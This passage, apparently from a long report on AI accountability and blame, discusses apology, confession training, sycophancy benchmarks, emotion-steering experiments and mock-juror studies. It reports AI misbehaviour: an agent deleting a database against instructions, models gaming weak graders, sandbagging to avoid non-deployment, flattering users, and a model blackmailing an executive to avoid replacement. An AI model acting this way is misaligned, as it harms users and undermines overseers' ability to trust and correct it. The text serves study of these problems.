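The agent's explanation is harder to assess. A person might say "I panicked" after a blunder like this, but neither man's posts establish that anything like panic occurred in the model. An empty query result may have prompted the command, which is a more modest claim that someone could test by giving the agent the same result again. The remark about panic also draws attention to the agent's state of mind, while Masad's remedy addressed the development tool's access to live data. The agent didn't set up that access and couldn't have changed it, so an admission limited to its own failings would have left out an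 important part of the cause.

### Written rules and training to confess

Developers have published what they want a model to do after a mistake. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to "take ownership" of its mistakes, care about the consequences and try to learn from them, but without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation. It also says a good professional is honest about what they did and didn't do. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models shouldn't change their stance solely to agree with the user. Apologizing for a right answer doesn't serve the aims of either document.

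Training may reward a model for leaving out its failures, which works against a rule that it should admit them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to address this by rewarding admissions separately. After the model answers, it receives an instruction to write a confession that lists everything it was supposed to do, says whether it did each thing, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate scoring model then rewards the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

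In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they think a model will usually learn to confess honestly, even when it learns to cheat on the task itself. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer with a fake solution, it will learn to cheat. When it has to confess, a lie might again fool the scorer 50% of the time. But an honest confession is easy to write and check, since the model only has to point to the fake. If the scorer accepts honest confessions 90% of the time, the model does better by telling the truth. The argument holds even if the scorer is bad at catching lies, as long as it accepts honest confessions more often than false ones.

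OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. From OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher.

In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak scorer for both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The scorer was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, the model's answers fooled the scorer more often, but the model also confessed more reliably, and by the end it confessed almost every time. This supports the argument about incentives, although a false word count is unusually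 easy to confess to.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. In most of their tests, the trained model was more likely to admit to bad behaviour. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model read that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In many of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted that it had given wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Someone deciding whether to trust the model would most want to know that motive.

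These results come from OpenAI's own small-scale experiments, and the company says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The confessions also differ from what we would normally call owning up. The model confesses because it is instructed to, it addresses whoever reads the report rather than the person harmed, and the training doesn't penalise it for what it confesses. The lack of a penalty is probably necessary, because models punished for what they confessed might learn to confess less.

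The method also works less well for honest mistakes, since most of the missed confessions came from models that had misunderstood an instruction or hadn't realised that anything was wrong. If the bookkeeping agent were trained this way, it would probably admit to knowingly deleting client records, but if it had mistaken the bakery's folder for test data, it might sincerely report that it had left all client records alone.

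## How do current assistants respond to a user's emotions?

An angry or hurt message gives an assistant a reason to check whether it did something wrong. If the coding agent only tells the bakery's owner how upsetting the loss must be, she learns nothing new. Current assistants are very good at writing soothing replies. There is much less evidence that a user's distress makes them look for their own mistakes, and some evidence that they soothe users regardless of the facts.

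### Compassion ratings

Readers tend to find an AI system's sympathetic messages more compassionate than a person's. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in Canada and the United States. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, and collected replies from people and from a version of GPT-4. In the first two experiments, five people wrote the human replies; students and research assistants had picked them from a group of ten for their compassionate writing. In the other two, volunteers at a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies. Participants read one AI reply and one human reply to each account and rated both for compassion from 1 to 5.

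In the first experiment, the AI replies scored 4.08 on average and the human ones 3.50. The effect size (the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap across participants) was 0.73, which psychologists would usually call medium to large. The crisis volunteers did no better than the selected amateurs. In the third experiment, the volunteers scored 3.47 and the AI scored 4.08. The AI's advantage was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the last experiment, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were, and the gap was widest for caring (3.24 against 2.69).

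In the second and third experiments, about half the participants saw labels saying whether a person or an AI had written each reply. The labels reduced the AI's lead by more than half, from 0.65 points to 0.27 in the second experiment and from 0.83 to 0.38 in the third. In the third experiment, participants who saw the labels still chose the AI reply as better 62% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't.

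A serious limitation is that participants rated replies to other people's troubles. In an earlier study described by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, people rated replies they had received themselves and felt equally heard by human and AI replies that were accurately labelled. Crisis volunteers also normally talk on the phone, so a written paragraph may not show them at their best. The bigger problem for accountability is that nobody in the experiments was complaining about the person or AI that replied. The replies could show that the writer had recognised an emotion and could offer comfort, but not that the writer would examine its own conduct.

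### The same words from a person or a machine

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to the same AI-generated replies when they are attributed to a person rather than an AI. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants received replies to their own emotional situations. They rated the replies attributed to a person as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected, unprompted, that an AI had helped the supposed human.

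Participants also tended to choose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some were willing to wait days or weeks for a reply from a person rather than get one from a chatbot immediately.

These results are compatible with those of Ovsyannikova and colleagues. According to the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, people rate AI-written language as more empathic, but rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. In the Toronto comparison, the better wording had a larger effect than the label. Rubin and colleagues kept the wording constant, so their results show only the effect of the label.

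The loss came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. A general dislike of AI should have affected other replies about as much, so it seems more likely that people take such messages as evidence that someone has spent time on them and wishes them well. This fits Strawson's claim that we care a great deal about the attitudes behind what others do to us. It also suggests that many users already doubt that there is any goodwill behind an assistant's sympathy, even if they like how it writes.

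### Social sycophancy

Warmth becomes a problem when it replaces an honest view of what happened. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) study this in *Social Sycophancy* with a benchmark called ELEPHANT. They use the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They call a model socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming the user's actions or by avoiding correction when the user needs it. Unlike older measures of sycophancy, ELEPHANT doesn't require the user to state a belief that researchers can check against the facts.

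Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered in earlier studies. They compared the replies on four behaviours:

- Emotional validation, which means reassuring the user without any criticism. The models did this in 76% of replies and people in 22%.
- Indirect language, such as hedging or offering suggestions instead of plain advice: 87% against 20%.
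- Indirect action. The reply suggests only ways of coping, such as breathing exercises, when the user might need to leave a bad relationship. The models did this in 53% of replies and people in 17%.
- Accepting the user's framing: 90% against 60%. One user who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies, whereas a person replied that fear is a valuable friend.

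The paper's headline result is that models preserve face 47% more than people do. That figure appears to be the average of these four gaps in percentage points.

The fifth behaviour, moral endorsement, is telling users who have behaved badly that they were not in the wrong. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts whose top comment said the user was. On average, 42% of the models' responses said the user was not, ranging from 18% to 65% depending on the model. In one post, the user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o's response called the intention to clean up "commendable".

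Some of the reassuring replies in these figures may have been appropriate. Someone who can't stop worrying about an unanswered text, for example, may need reassurance more than criticism. Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human replies as correct, and Reddit's verdicts come from one fairly blunt community. GPT-4o did the labelling, though it agreed with the majority of three human annotators more than 83% of the time. The result on moral endorsement is the most worrying, because the models' replies supported users at the expense of the people those users had wronged.

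Cheng and colleagues also found that the preference datasets developers use in training reward socially sycophantic replies. This makes the compassion ratings look less reassuring. If people prefer comforting replies and developers train on those preferences, a model may learn to comfort people when it should check what happened.

### Taking both sides

An assistant that treated a user's hurt as evidence would respond differently to fair and unfair complaints. One way to test this is to present the same quarrel from both sides, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) did with 1,000 conflicts from the Reddit forum. In one, a 15-year-old was angry that her mother had gone to a bar without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asked whether she was wrong to go out. A model counted as morally sycophantic if it told both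 sides they were not in the wrong.

Klem and Peters also asked whether ordinary users get the same treatment as researchers. Most tests of sycophancy use the API, the interface for software developers, but the public uses an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters tested four models through both the API and the app or website, collecting 57,000 replies. The table shows how often the replies were socially sycophantic, averaged over validation, indirectness, framing and moral sycophancy.

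| Model | Consumer website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on their websites than through their APIs. DeepSeek was less sycophantic on its website because of the two-sided test, in which it cleared both parties in 43% of conflicts there, compared with 82.3% through the API. The study can't show which product features caused these differences. Instructions to be warm and supportive are a plausible cause for the other three models, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

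The averages probably overstate the problem because they include validation and indirectness, which Klem and Peters accept can be ordinary politeness. The test with two sides is stronger evidence, but it allowed only two answers and no explanation. In some family quarrels neither person has done much wrong, even if Reddit users took a side, so clearing both is not always a contradiction. The results also include no new human comparison, so they don't show whether models have improved since 2025. Still, a model that clears whoever is asking is not using the complaint to work out who did what.

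In most of these posts, the user is the one who may have hurt somebody. When a user angrily complains about the assistant, the assistant may be the one at fault, and its tendency to protect the user's face might make it confess too readily. That would fit the earlier finding that stronger challenges lead to more apologies.

### Emotion patterns inside a model

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines what happens inside a model when it deals with emotion. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word. They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. After removing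 some variation that also appeared in neutral text, they had a pattern of activity for each emotion.

The patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt really great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the pattern for "terrified" grew stronger, though the user still sounded delighted. The model was responding to the danger as well as the mood. The researchers also found separate patterns for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, so the model can represent an angry user without preparing an angry reply.

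One of their test messages is similar to the bakery owner's complaint. The user says that the model's last response was completely unhelpful and that they feel they wasted their time. Sonnet 4.5 began, "I appreciate you being direct with me. You're right to call that out". But the message seems to have been the whole conversation, so there was apparently no earlier response to criticize. The sample stops after 20 tokens (pieces of words), just after the words "if my response", so the model may have gone on to ask what was wrong, but it had already accepted the criticism. In all eight messages of this set, including one about a boring sales report, the pattern for "loving" grew stronger just before the model replied.

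To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened them while the model was working, a technique known as steering. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested that they might be forgetting the paintings that hadn't come true, and proposed a test with a dated, sealed painting. Strengthening "loving" led the model to tell the user not to fear their "gift", while weakening it led the model to raise much the same doubts as the unsteered model, but more bluntly.

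Other patterns affected more serious misconduct. The researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests it couldn't pass honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" pattern and about 70% when they strongly increased it. In an invented scenario, an earlier version of the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 22% of runs when the researchers left these patterns unchanged, 72% when they moderately strengthened "desperate", and none when they strengthened "calm". Cheating sometimes increased even when the model's writing showed no desperation. A calm tone is therefore not reliable evidence of a model's internal state, and an apologetic tone may not be either.

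### Why the researchers don't infer feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions". They mean that the model behaves somewhat like a person who has the emotion, and that an internal representation of the emotion helps cause that behavior. They say they are not concluding that the model feels anything, and their experiments didn't test for experience. Representing anger makes it easier to predict what an angry customer will write next, so the model could have learned these representations the same way it learned grammar.

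Some of the findings also differ from what we would expect of a person's feelings. The model uses the same patterns for itself, the user and characters in fiction. The patterns mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model also has no heartbeat or hormones, which some theories treat as essential to emotion. The researchers caution that a language model might not need a lasting mood, since it can look back at earlier text, and that their methods could have missed one.

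These experiments bear on whether an assistant can be moved to act differently, which is less demanding than whether it can feel. Whether responsibility requires feeling is a separate dispute. The experiments are evidence that an assistant's emotional language is more than a surface style, because the patterns behind it can change what the model does. But the "loving" pattern made the model agree with people, which is different from moving it to put something right.

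The 171 words include "guilty", "remorseful" and "sorry", so researchers could run a more direct test with the same methods. They could compare how strong the guilt pattern is when a model has made an error and when a user wrongly accuses it of one. They could then strengthen the pattern and see whether the model rechecks its work or just apologises more. If it apologised equally for real and imaginary errors, that would suggest that its "guilt" responds to the accusation rather than the error.

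### Does empathy need a cost?

Some people think that whether a sympathetic reply helps matters much more than who or what wrote it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that empathy is an interaction, so the recipient might benefit even if the system feels nothing. Human helpers get tired, have other cases, and sometimes hold back to protect themselves. People also feel for those they love more readily than for strangers, while a chatbot is available to anyone at any hour. Many users find it easier to tell a machine something embarrassing. In one study that Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite, people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

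Critics reply that this kind of comfort misleads people about the relationship they are in. In *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Bertina and Shakeri of the company Bertix AI argue that chatbots offer "advisory intimacy without a subject". The user seems to have an adviser who understands, but there is nobody there who understands or can answer for the advice. They quote Sherry Turkle, who says such technology offers "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". A friend gives up time to listen to you, and may have to tell you something you don't want to hear. Bertina and Shakeri worry most about lonely or anxious people, who may not be able to afford a counsellor and may judge a chatbot's advice by its confident tone.

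A label saying "AI" may not solve this problem. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. They think people can know they are talking to a computer and still respond as if it understood them. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that as people come to assume every message is AI-generated, even human words may begin to feel hollow.

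The defenders are right that help can be real without any feeling behind it, but they need evidence about what happens to people afterwards, which high compassion ratings don't provide. The raters judged how replies sounded, not whether the advice was good, and most of the experiments involved short exchanges. Ovsyannikova and colleagues themselves warn that relying too much on empathic AI could reinforce problematic behaviour and lead people to expect unconditional support. The title of a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and co-authors states that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". If this holds over longer use, a comforting reply can still leave the user worse off.

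The critics' argument seems weaker when nobody has done anything wrong. If someone's dog has died, a kind message may be the only help anyone can give, and it is hard to see what the sender must sacrifice. People can also express sympathy with little effort, as when a call-centre worker reads it from a script.

The argument is much stronger when the assistant, or the firm behind it, has caused the harm. The bakery's owner doesn't mainly need comfort, and a kind reply may lead her to think that somebody is dealing with the problem. If nobody is, the reply has misled her, even if she knows that software wrote it. The agent could instead say it is sorry that she has lost so much work, report her message to the firm, and tell her who will phone her in the morning. Someone at the firm has to spend time on the call, and she will know by lunchtime whether it came.

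## Does it make sense to blame an AI system, and do people do it?

The bakery's owner may still be angry with the agent after the firm phones her as promised, apologises and offers to pay for the lost records. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that it can make sense to blame an AI system even if the system isn't blameworthy. They think whether blame makes sense depends on what it would achieve, whereas blameworthiness depends on what kind of agent the system is and what it did.

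Their argument has two premises. The first is that blaming people does several valuable things. The second is that if blaming some other kind of thing would still do enough of these, we have a reason to blame things of that kind. They call this a pro tanto reason, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. So the argument shows only that the owner has some reason to blame the agent, not that the owner ought to.

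Altehenger and Menges apply this to systems that meet List's three basic conditions for agency, and they think many systems already do. They use "blame" broadly to include open anger, unvoiced resentment, and even calmly unfriending someone on social media.

### What blame could still achieve

Some people think blame is valuable because it gives the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame can do this with an AI system. Blame usually hurts people, but current systems probably feel no pain, and it is hard to see which of their goals blame would frustrate. Altehenger and Menges don't regard this as a great loss, because they reject the idea that harming the guilty is good in itself. Anyone who accepts that idea will think that blaming a machine misses the main point of blame.

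Blame can also change how someone behaves. An AI system could register complaints and pass them to a person who reprograms it, or it could learn from them directly. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle in principle to either. They think a machine might respond better than people, since a well-programmed one wouldn't blame its accuser in return, and weakness of will couldn't stop it from acting on what it had learned.

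This seems too optimistic about current assistants. Despite its training, Replit's agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database against his instructions. A model that learns from angry users may learn only to placate them. The bakery owner's complaint can change the model itself only if it reaches the developer, who would probably find a calm description of the fault more useful.

Blame can also start a conversation about the wrong. If you tell a friend that her joke about you was mean, she can explain herself, defend the joke or ask you to forgive her. Altehenger and Menges thought that AI systems couldn't yet take part in such a conversation, because even their designers couldn't say why they reached one conclusion and not another. But they argue that blaming an AI system can start a conversation among the rest of us. We discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders, for example, although none of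 them is alive to reply, and this may help us understand our own obligations better.

Blame can also serve as protest. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of the safety of pedestrians. Pedestrians who object are standing up for themselves, whether or not the car understands. Blame also signals to other people what the blamer cares about. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a diner who speaks up shows the customers kept waiting that she is on their side. Altehenger and Menges add that such reactions are fairly good evidence of what someone values, because they are often nearly automatic and hard to fake.

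These two functions of blame carry over best to AI systems because they require so little of the target. For that same reason, they give us little reason to blame the machine rather than someone else. The pedestrians could protest against the company, which set the car's priorities and is the party that can change them. The restaurant case gives a stronger reason to blame the robot, since the manager may be out and the customers need support now. Even there, the diner could call what happened disgraceful without blaming the robot.

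### Can a model give its reasons now?

In a footnote, Altehenger and Menges consider whether people already have moral conversations with models like ChatGPT. They answer that these systems can't explain or justify their decisions, and that it is unclear whether the systems can ask for forgiveness. The journal accepted their paper in April 2023, and many models will now defend a decision at length if a user objects to it.

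Explaining a decision means saying what led to it, while justifying it means giving reasons in its favour. The experiments on arithmetic and hints showed that the footnote is still largely right about explanation.

The claim about justification seems out of date. Suppose the agent says that deleting the folder was reasonable because its name began with "test". The owner can reply that the folder was full of invoices and that the agent had orders to leave client records alone. She can judge whether the agent's reason was good without knowing whether it caused the deletion, just as lawyers criticise a judge's written opinion without knowing why the judge really ruled that way. The agent may then concede the point or raise a new one.

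This still falls short of what many philosophers mean by answering for an act. *Should Care Robots Answer?* includes sincerity in its account of what makes an answer morally adequate. An agent that gives whatever justification is most likely to satisfy the owner isn't sincere, even if the justification is good. The owner can argue with the agent about whether the deletion was right, which she couldn't do with a self-driving car, but she has little basis for treating its answers as its own view.

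### Blame or management?

The last function is managing relationships. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that blaming someone roughly means judging that they have impaired your relationship and changing your attitudes to them accordingly. In his view, something can be a party to a relationship if it can make decisions and conforms to the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident.

Altehenger and Menges illustrate this with Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, whose most important duty is planning the work of the household staff. They imagine an AI system replacing him. Its users train it to put the staff plan first, and for a long time it does. Then it starts to prioritize searching the internet for deals, and its faulty plans lead to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order a new one. Altehenger and Menges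 count this as blame, and compare it to a donor's giving less to Greenpeace after one of its activists injured spectators by parachuting into a football stadium.

But people also stop relying on a boiler that keeps breaking down, and nobody would say that this is blame in the relevant sense. Altehenger and Menges could reply that the system had the wrong priorities, whereas the boiler has none. That is a real difference, but replacing something because of its priorities can still be a way of managing it. The response they describe looks very much like Strawson's objective attitude.

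Tollon thinks we should take the objective attitude to AI systems, and he compares it with how we treat small children. We may punish a child because it will help her develop, without thinking that she deserves it. Tollon asks whether anger at an AI system is fitting, which is different from whether it is useful. If someone offered you £100 to get angry with your toaster, you would have a reason to try, but the toaster still wouldn't be a fitting object of anger. Altehenger and Menges can accept this, because they say that blame is fully appropriate only if it is also fitting and deserved, which requires a blameworthy target. They and Tollon could therefore both be right, since blaming an AI system might do some good even though the system isn't a fitting object of blame.

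Tigard starts from the practice of holding others responsible, instead of first asking what a machine would need in order to be responsible. We already fine companies, for instance, though a company probably can't respond to a fine as a person would. We might similarly correct or sanction an AI system, or design it to respond to our demands. Tigard admits this would differ from the more robust responsibility we attribute to people. According to *Find the Gap*, he wants to make such systems more answerable to the people they affect, but accepts that machines can't answer for themselves as moral agents.

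*Find the Gap* objects that he gives no clear account of what justifies these practices. It turns to Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that holding people responsible is justified partly because it helps make them more responsible. Applied directly to an AI system, this argument would justify blame only if blame improved the system, so it would depend on the doubtful second function. It would also justify far less than Altehenger and Menges want, since a protest can succeed without improving its target.

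Tigard also denies that AI systems create a responsibility gap. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument, either we can trace the harm to responsible people, in which case there is no gap, or nobody is a fitting subject of blame, in which case it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame. This would do little to console the bakery's owner if everyone had taken reasonable care. Tollon notes that people don't necessarily stop feeling an emotion when they learn that it is unfitting. Andrew Rebera, who approaches these cases from the victim's side, points out that victims may be left unable to make sense of their own anger. The owner would know that her anger was about a real loss, three years of work, but every possible target for it would be the wrong one, and compensation wouldn't resolve that.

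### Blaming the machine when a person is at fault

We normally avoid blaming people who aren't blameworthy because it is unfair to them. Altehenger and Menges argue that this objection mostly doesn't apply to AI systems, because blame doesn't seem to harm them. They do not claim that AI systems have no moral status, and the argument would change if a system could suffer from blame.

The more serious objection is that blaming the agent may draw attention away from the firm or the developer. Altehenger and Menges accept this worry. Their main answer is that they defend only a reason to blame the agent, which other reasons can outweigh, so we may sometimes have to blame only the company. They add that in some cases no person or company is to blame, so blaming the agent shields no one. In other cases the culprit is absent and a victim needs immediate support, as in the restaurant example.

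The second answer requires us to know that nobody is at fault, which is often in dispute. Soon after the deletion, the owner can't tell whether the firm was careless, and blaming the agent might keep her from finding out. How much this matters depends on whether people who blame a machine blame the humans less.

### Experiments on who gets the blame

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier experiments with mixed results. In a 2018 experiment, participants read about publicised AI failures. When the failure was a moral violation, they attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated one shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated one less. In 2021, Matija Franklin and colleagues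 found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer reported in 2021 that people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot fairly similarly for the same conduct, and attributed similar mental states to them. In a related experiment, Kneer and Stuart described an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Participants were willing to say that the system knew of a substantial risk, which is roughly what lawyers mean by recklessness, and those who said so blamed it more. They were more willing to attribute recklessness to a more sophisticated system, and its sophistication also seemed to shift blame away from its human user. This is some evidence for the worry that blaming AI systems shields people from blame.

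Nguyen and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which people who have blamed an AI system learn that they can't. A court can't find an AI system at fault, so real verdicts don't show whether jurors would have blamed it. The researchers recruited 199 adults in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, as online mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases involving a loss of $100,000.

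One case is similar to the bakery case. The owner of an electronics shop shares a server with a restaurant owner, but doesn't label or back up the files. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds the shop's data. The system finds the server full, assumes that order data more than a week old no longer matters, and deletes it without asking. In the other cases, a scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with a kidney condition damages his kidneys on a weight-loss plan, and a chatbot reveals an unpublished novel.

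The participants first learned a simplified version of legal fault, which requires a lack of reasonable care, a harm that would probably not have happened otherwise, and a harm that people could foresee. They then judged the cases in three rounds:

- In the first round, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user who gave the AI system its task, the company that developed and deployed it, and the system itself.
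- Before the second round, they learned that the AI system is not a legal person. They then divided the fault among the other three.
- In the third round, they learned some of the rules that courts use to turn fault into compensation, and saw what each party would have to pay as they entered their percentages.

In the first round, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of their cases. Participants assigned it some fault in 25% of all answers. That share was 40% for the leaked novel and 37% for the deleted data, but 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan, where nothing showed that the AI system's output had caused the harm. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault for the deletion because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35%, but said it could only delete what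 the company's settings allowed.

Most participants never blamed the machine, even though the form gave them the option. The fault participants assigned to the AI system correlated only weakly with how far they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel pain and pleasure (0.11), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. This suggests that someone can call a machine careless without thinking that it has much of an inner life. It doesn't contradict Kneer and Stuart, who asked about the system in the story rather than everyday systems.

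### Where the blame goes next

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for what happens when the AI system's share of the fault moves to the victim or the user instead of the company behind the system. Three participants happened to give identical answers about the leaked novel in the first round, but they revised them differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
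| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI system's 15 points to the company, so nothing leaked. To measure absolute leakage, the researchers subtract the rise in the company's share from the share the AI system had:

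leakage = AI system's first share − rise in company's share

For participant B, this is 15 − 7 = 8 points. For participant C, the company's share fell by 10, so the leakage is 15 + 10 = 25 points.

But participant B only scaled up the three remaining shares to fill the gap. The company's 40% became 40 / (100 − 15), or about 47%, and the other two shares grew in the same proportion. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculate proportional leakage, which counts only what goes beyond this rescaling. On that measure, participant B's answer shows no leakage and participant C's shows 17 points.

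Blame leaked in the absolute sense in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, or 73%. It went only to the user in 31 of them, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. It leaked in the proportional sense in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (The calculation is impossible for the two answers that had given the AI system all the fault.)

The 73% mainly shows that people don't automatically treat a system's fault as its company's. It would be a failure of justice only if the company ought to take on all of that fault, and Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to that view. The 27% is more worrying, though it is only about 7% of all the answers in the study. Some of it may also reflect ordinary changes of mind, because the study had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI system still on the form.

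Leakage can cost the victim money. Under a rule that deducts the victim's own share of the fault, the novelist could recover $90,000 on participant A's figures but only $75,000 on participant C's. Leakage to the user also matters if the user can't pay. It resembles the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine.

These results complicate the worry that blaming a machine lets its makers escape blame. Participants assigned the AI system some fault that they would otherwise have assigned to the user or the victim, not only to the company. One participant reasoned that "if a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden", but many others didn't follow that principle.

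The third round tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the payout they want. Some of the rules had a threshold at which the payout changes sharply, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who bears 50% of the fault. After learning of such a rule, participants crossed the threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only rules without thresholds. One participant cut the shop owner's share from 50% to 49% and repeated almost the same explanation. But the participants worked alone from short written descriptions, and a real jury that has heard the victim testify might be more tempted to adjust its findings.

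### Which apologies people want from a chatbot

How people react to a machine's error may also depend on how it apologises. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot. Three of the researchers are the philosophers who argued that a chatbot can offer at most a rote apology, so the experiment tests which responses users prefer, whether or not those responses count as apologies.

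Participants read conversations in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot in an error. In one, the chatbot gets the time of her booking wrong. In another, she says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and it suggests nursing or teaching. In the third, it cites an article that doesn't exist. The chatbot then corrects the error and offers one of three apologies. The rote apology is just "I'm sorry." The explanatory apology adds a cause, such as a time-zone mix-up. The empathic apology uses "I'm so sorry" and acknowledges how the error might affect her.

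For the wrong booking time, participants preferred the explanatory apology to the empathic one, and both to the rote one. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology and had no clear preference between the other two. For the invented citation, the explanatory apology again came first and the rote one last, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

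In about half of the reasons they gave for choosing an explanatory apology, people said they appreciated the explanation. Those who chose the rote apology mostly liked that it was short. People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, as were people who attributed less agency to chatbots. The latter finding suggests that people can want a considerate reply without thinking the chatbot is being considerate.

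Participants also mostly denied that chatbots are responsible for their actions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their own actions at 2.5 on average. Many explained that a chatbot is just code, or that the people behind it are responsible. Their preference for a fuller apology is therefore weak evidence that they were holding the chatbot to account, since they may have just found it more useful or more polite. The experiment also used only one example of each error. Every conversation ended with the error corrected and Alice satisfied, so the results can't show what people want when the harm is permanent, as it may be for the bakery.

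Developers should be cautious about using these preferences to design apologies. Users like explanations, but the experiment didn't ask participants to check whether any were true. In the career case, the chatbot said in its explanatory apology that its assumption reflected stereotypes in its training data. Some participants took this as an excuse, and Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that such an apology clearly take responsibility for the harm. But the training data may well have been part of the cause, and the chatbot didn't choose it. A developer that followed the recommendation too literally would have its chatbot accept blame for a fault that was partly the developer's own.

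## Can an AI system have standing in a moral community?

A moral community is a group whose members owe things to one another and can hold one another to account. Membership can be partial. Parents owe a newborn care, but nobody blames the baby for crying at night. Protesting about the coding agent may do the bakery's owner some good whether or not the agent is a member. But for her to make a demand of the agent itself, and perhaps forgive it later, the agent needs a position in the community from which it can answer her.

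### Four positions a member can hold

Most adults hold four positions at once, which makes it easy to mistake them for one:

- Being owed something. Babies hold this position without the other three, and many people think animals do too.
- Being open to blame. People blame companies, for instance, although hardly anyone thinks we owe a company kindness for its own sake.
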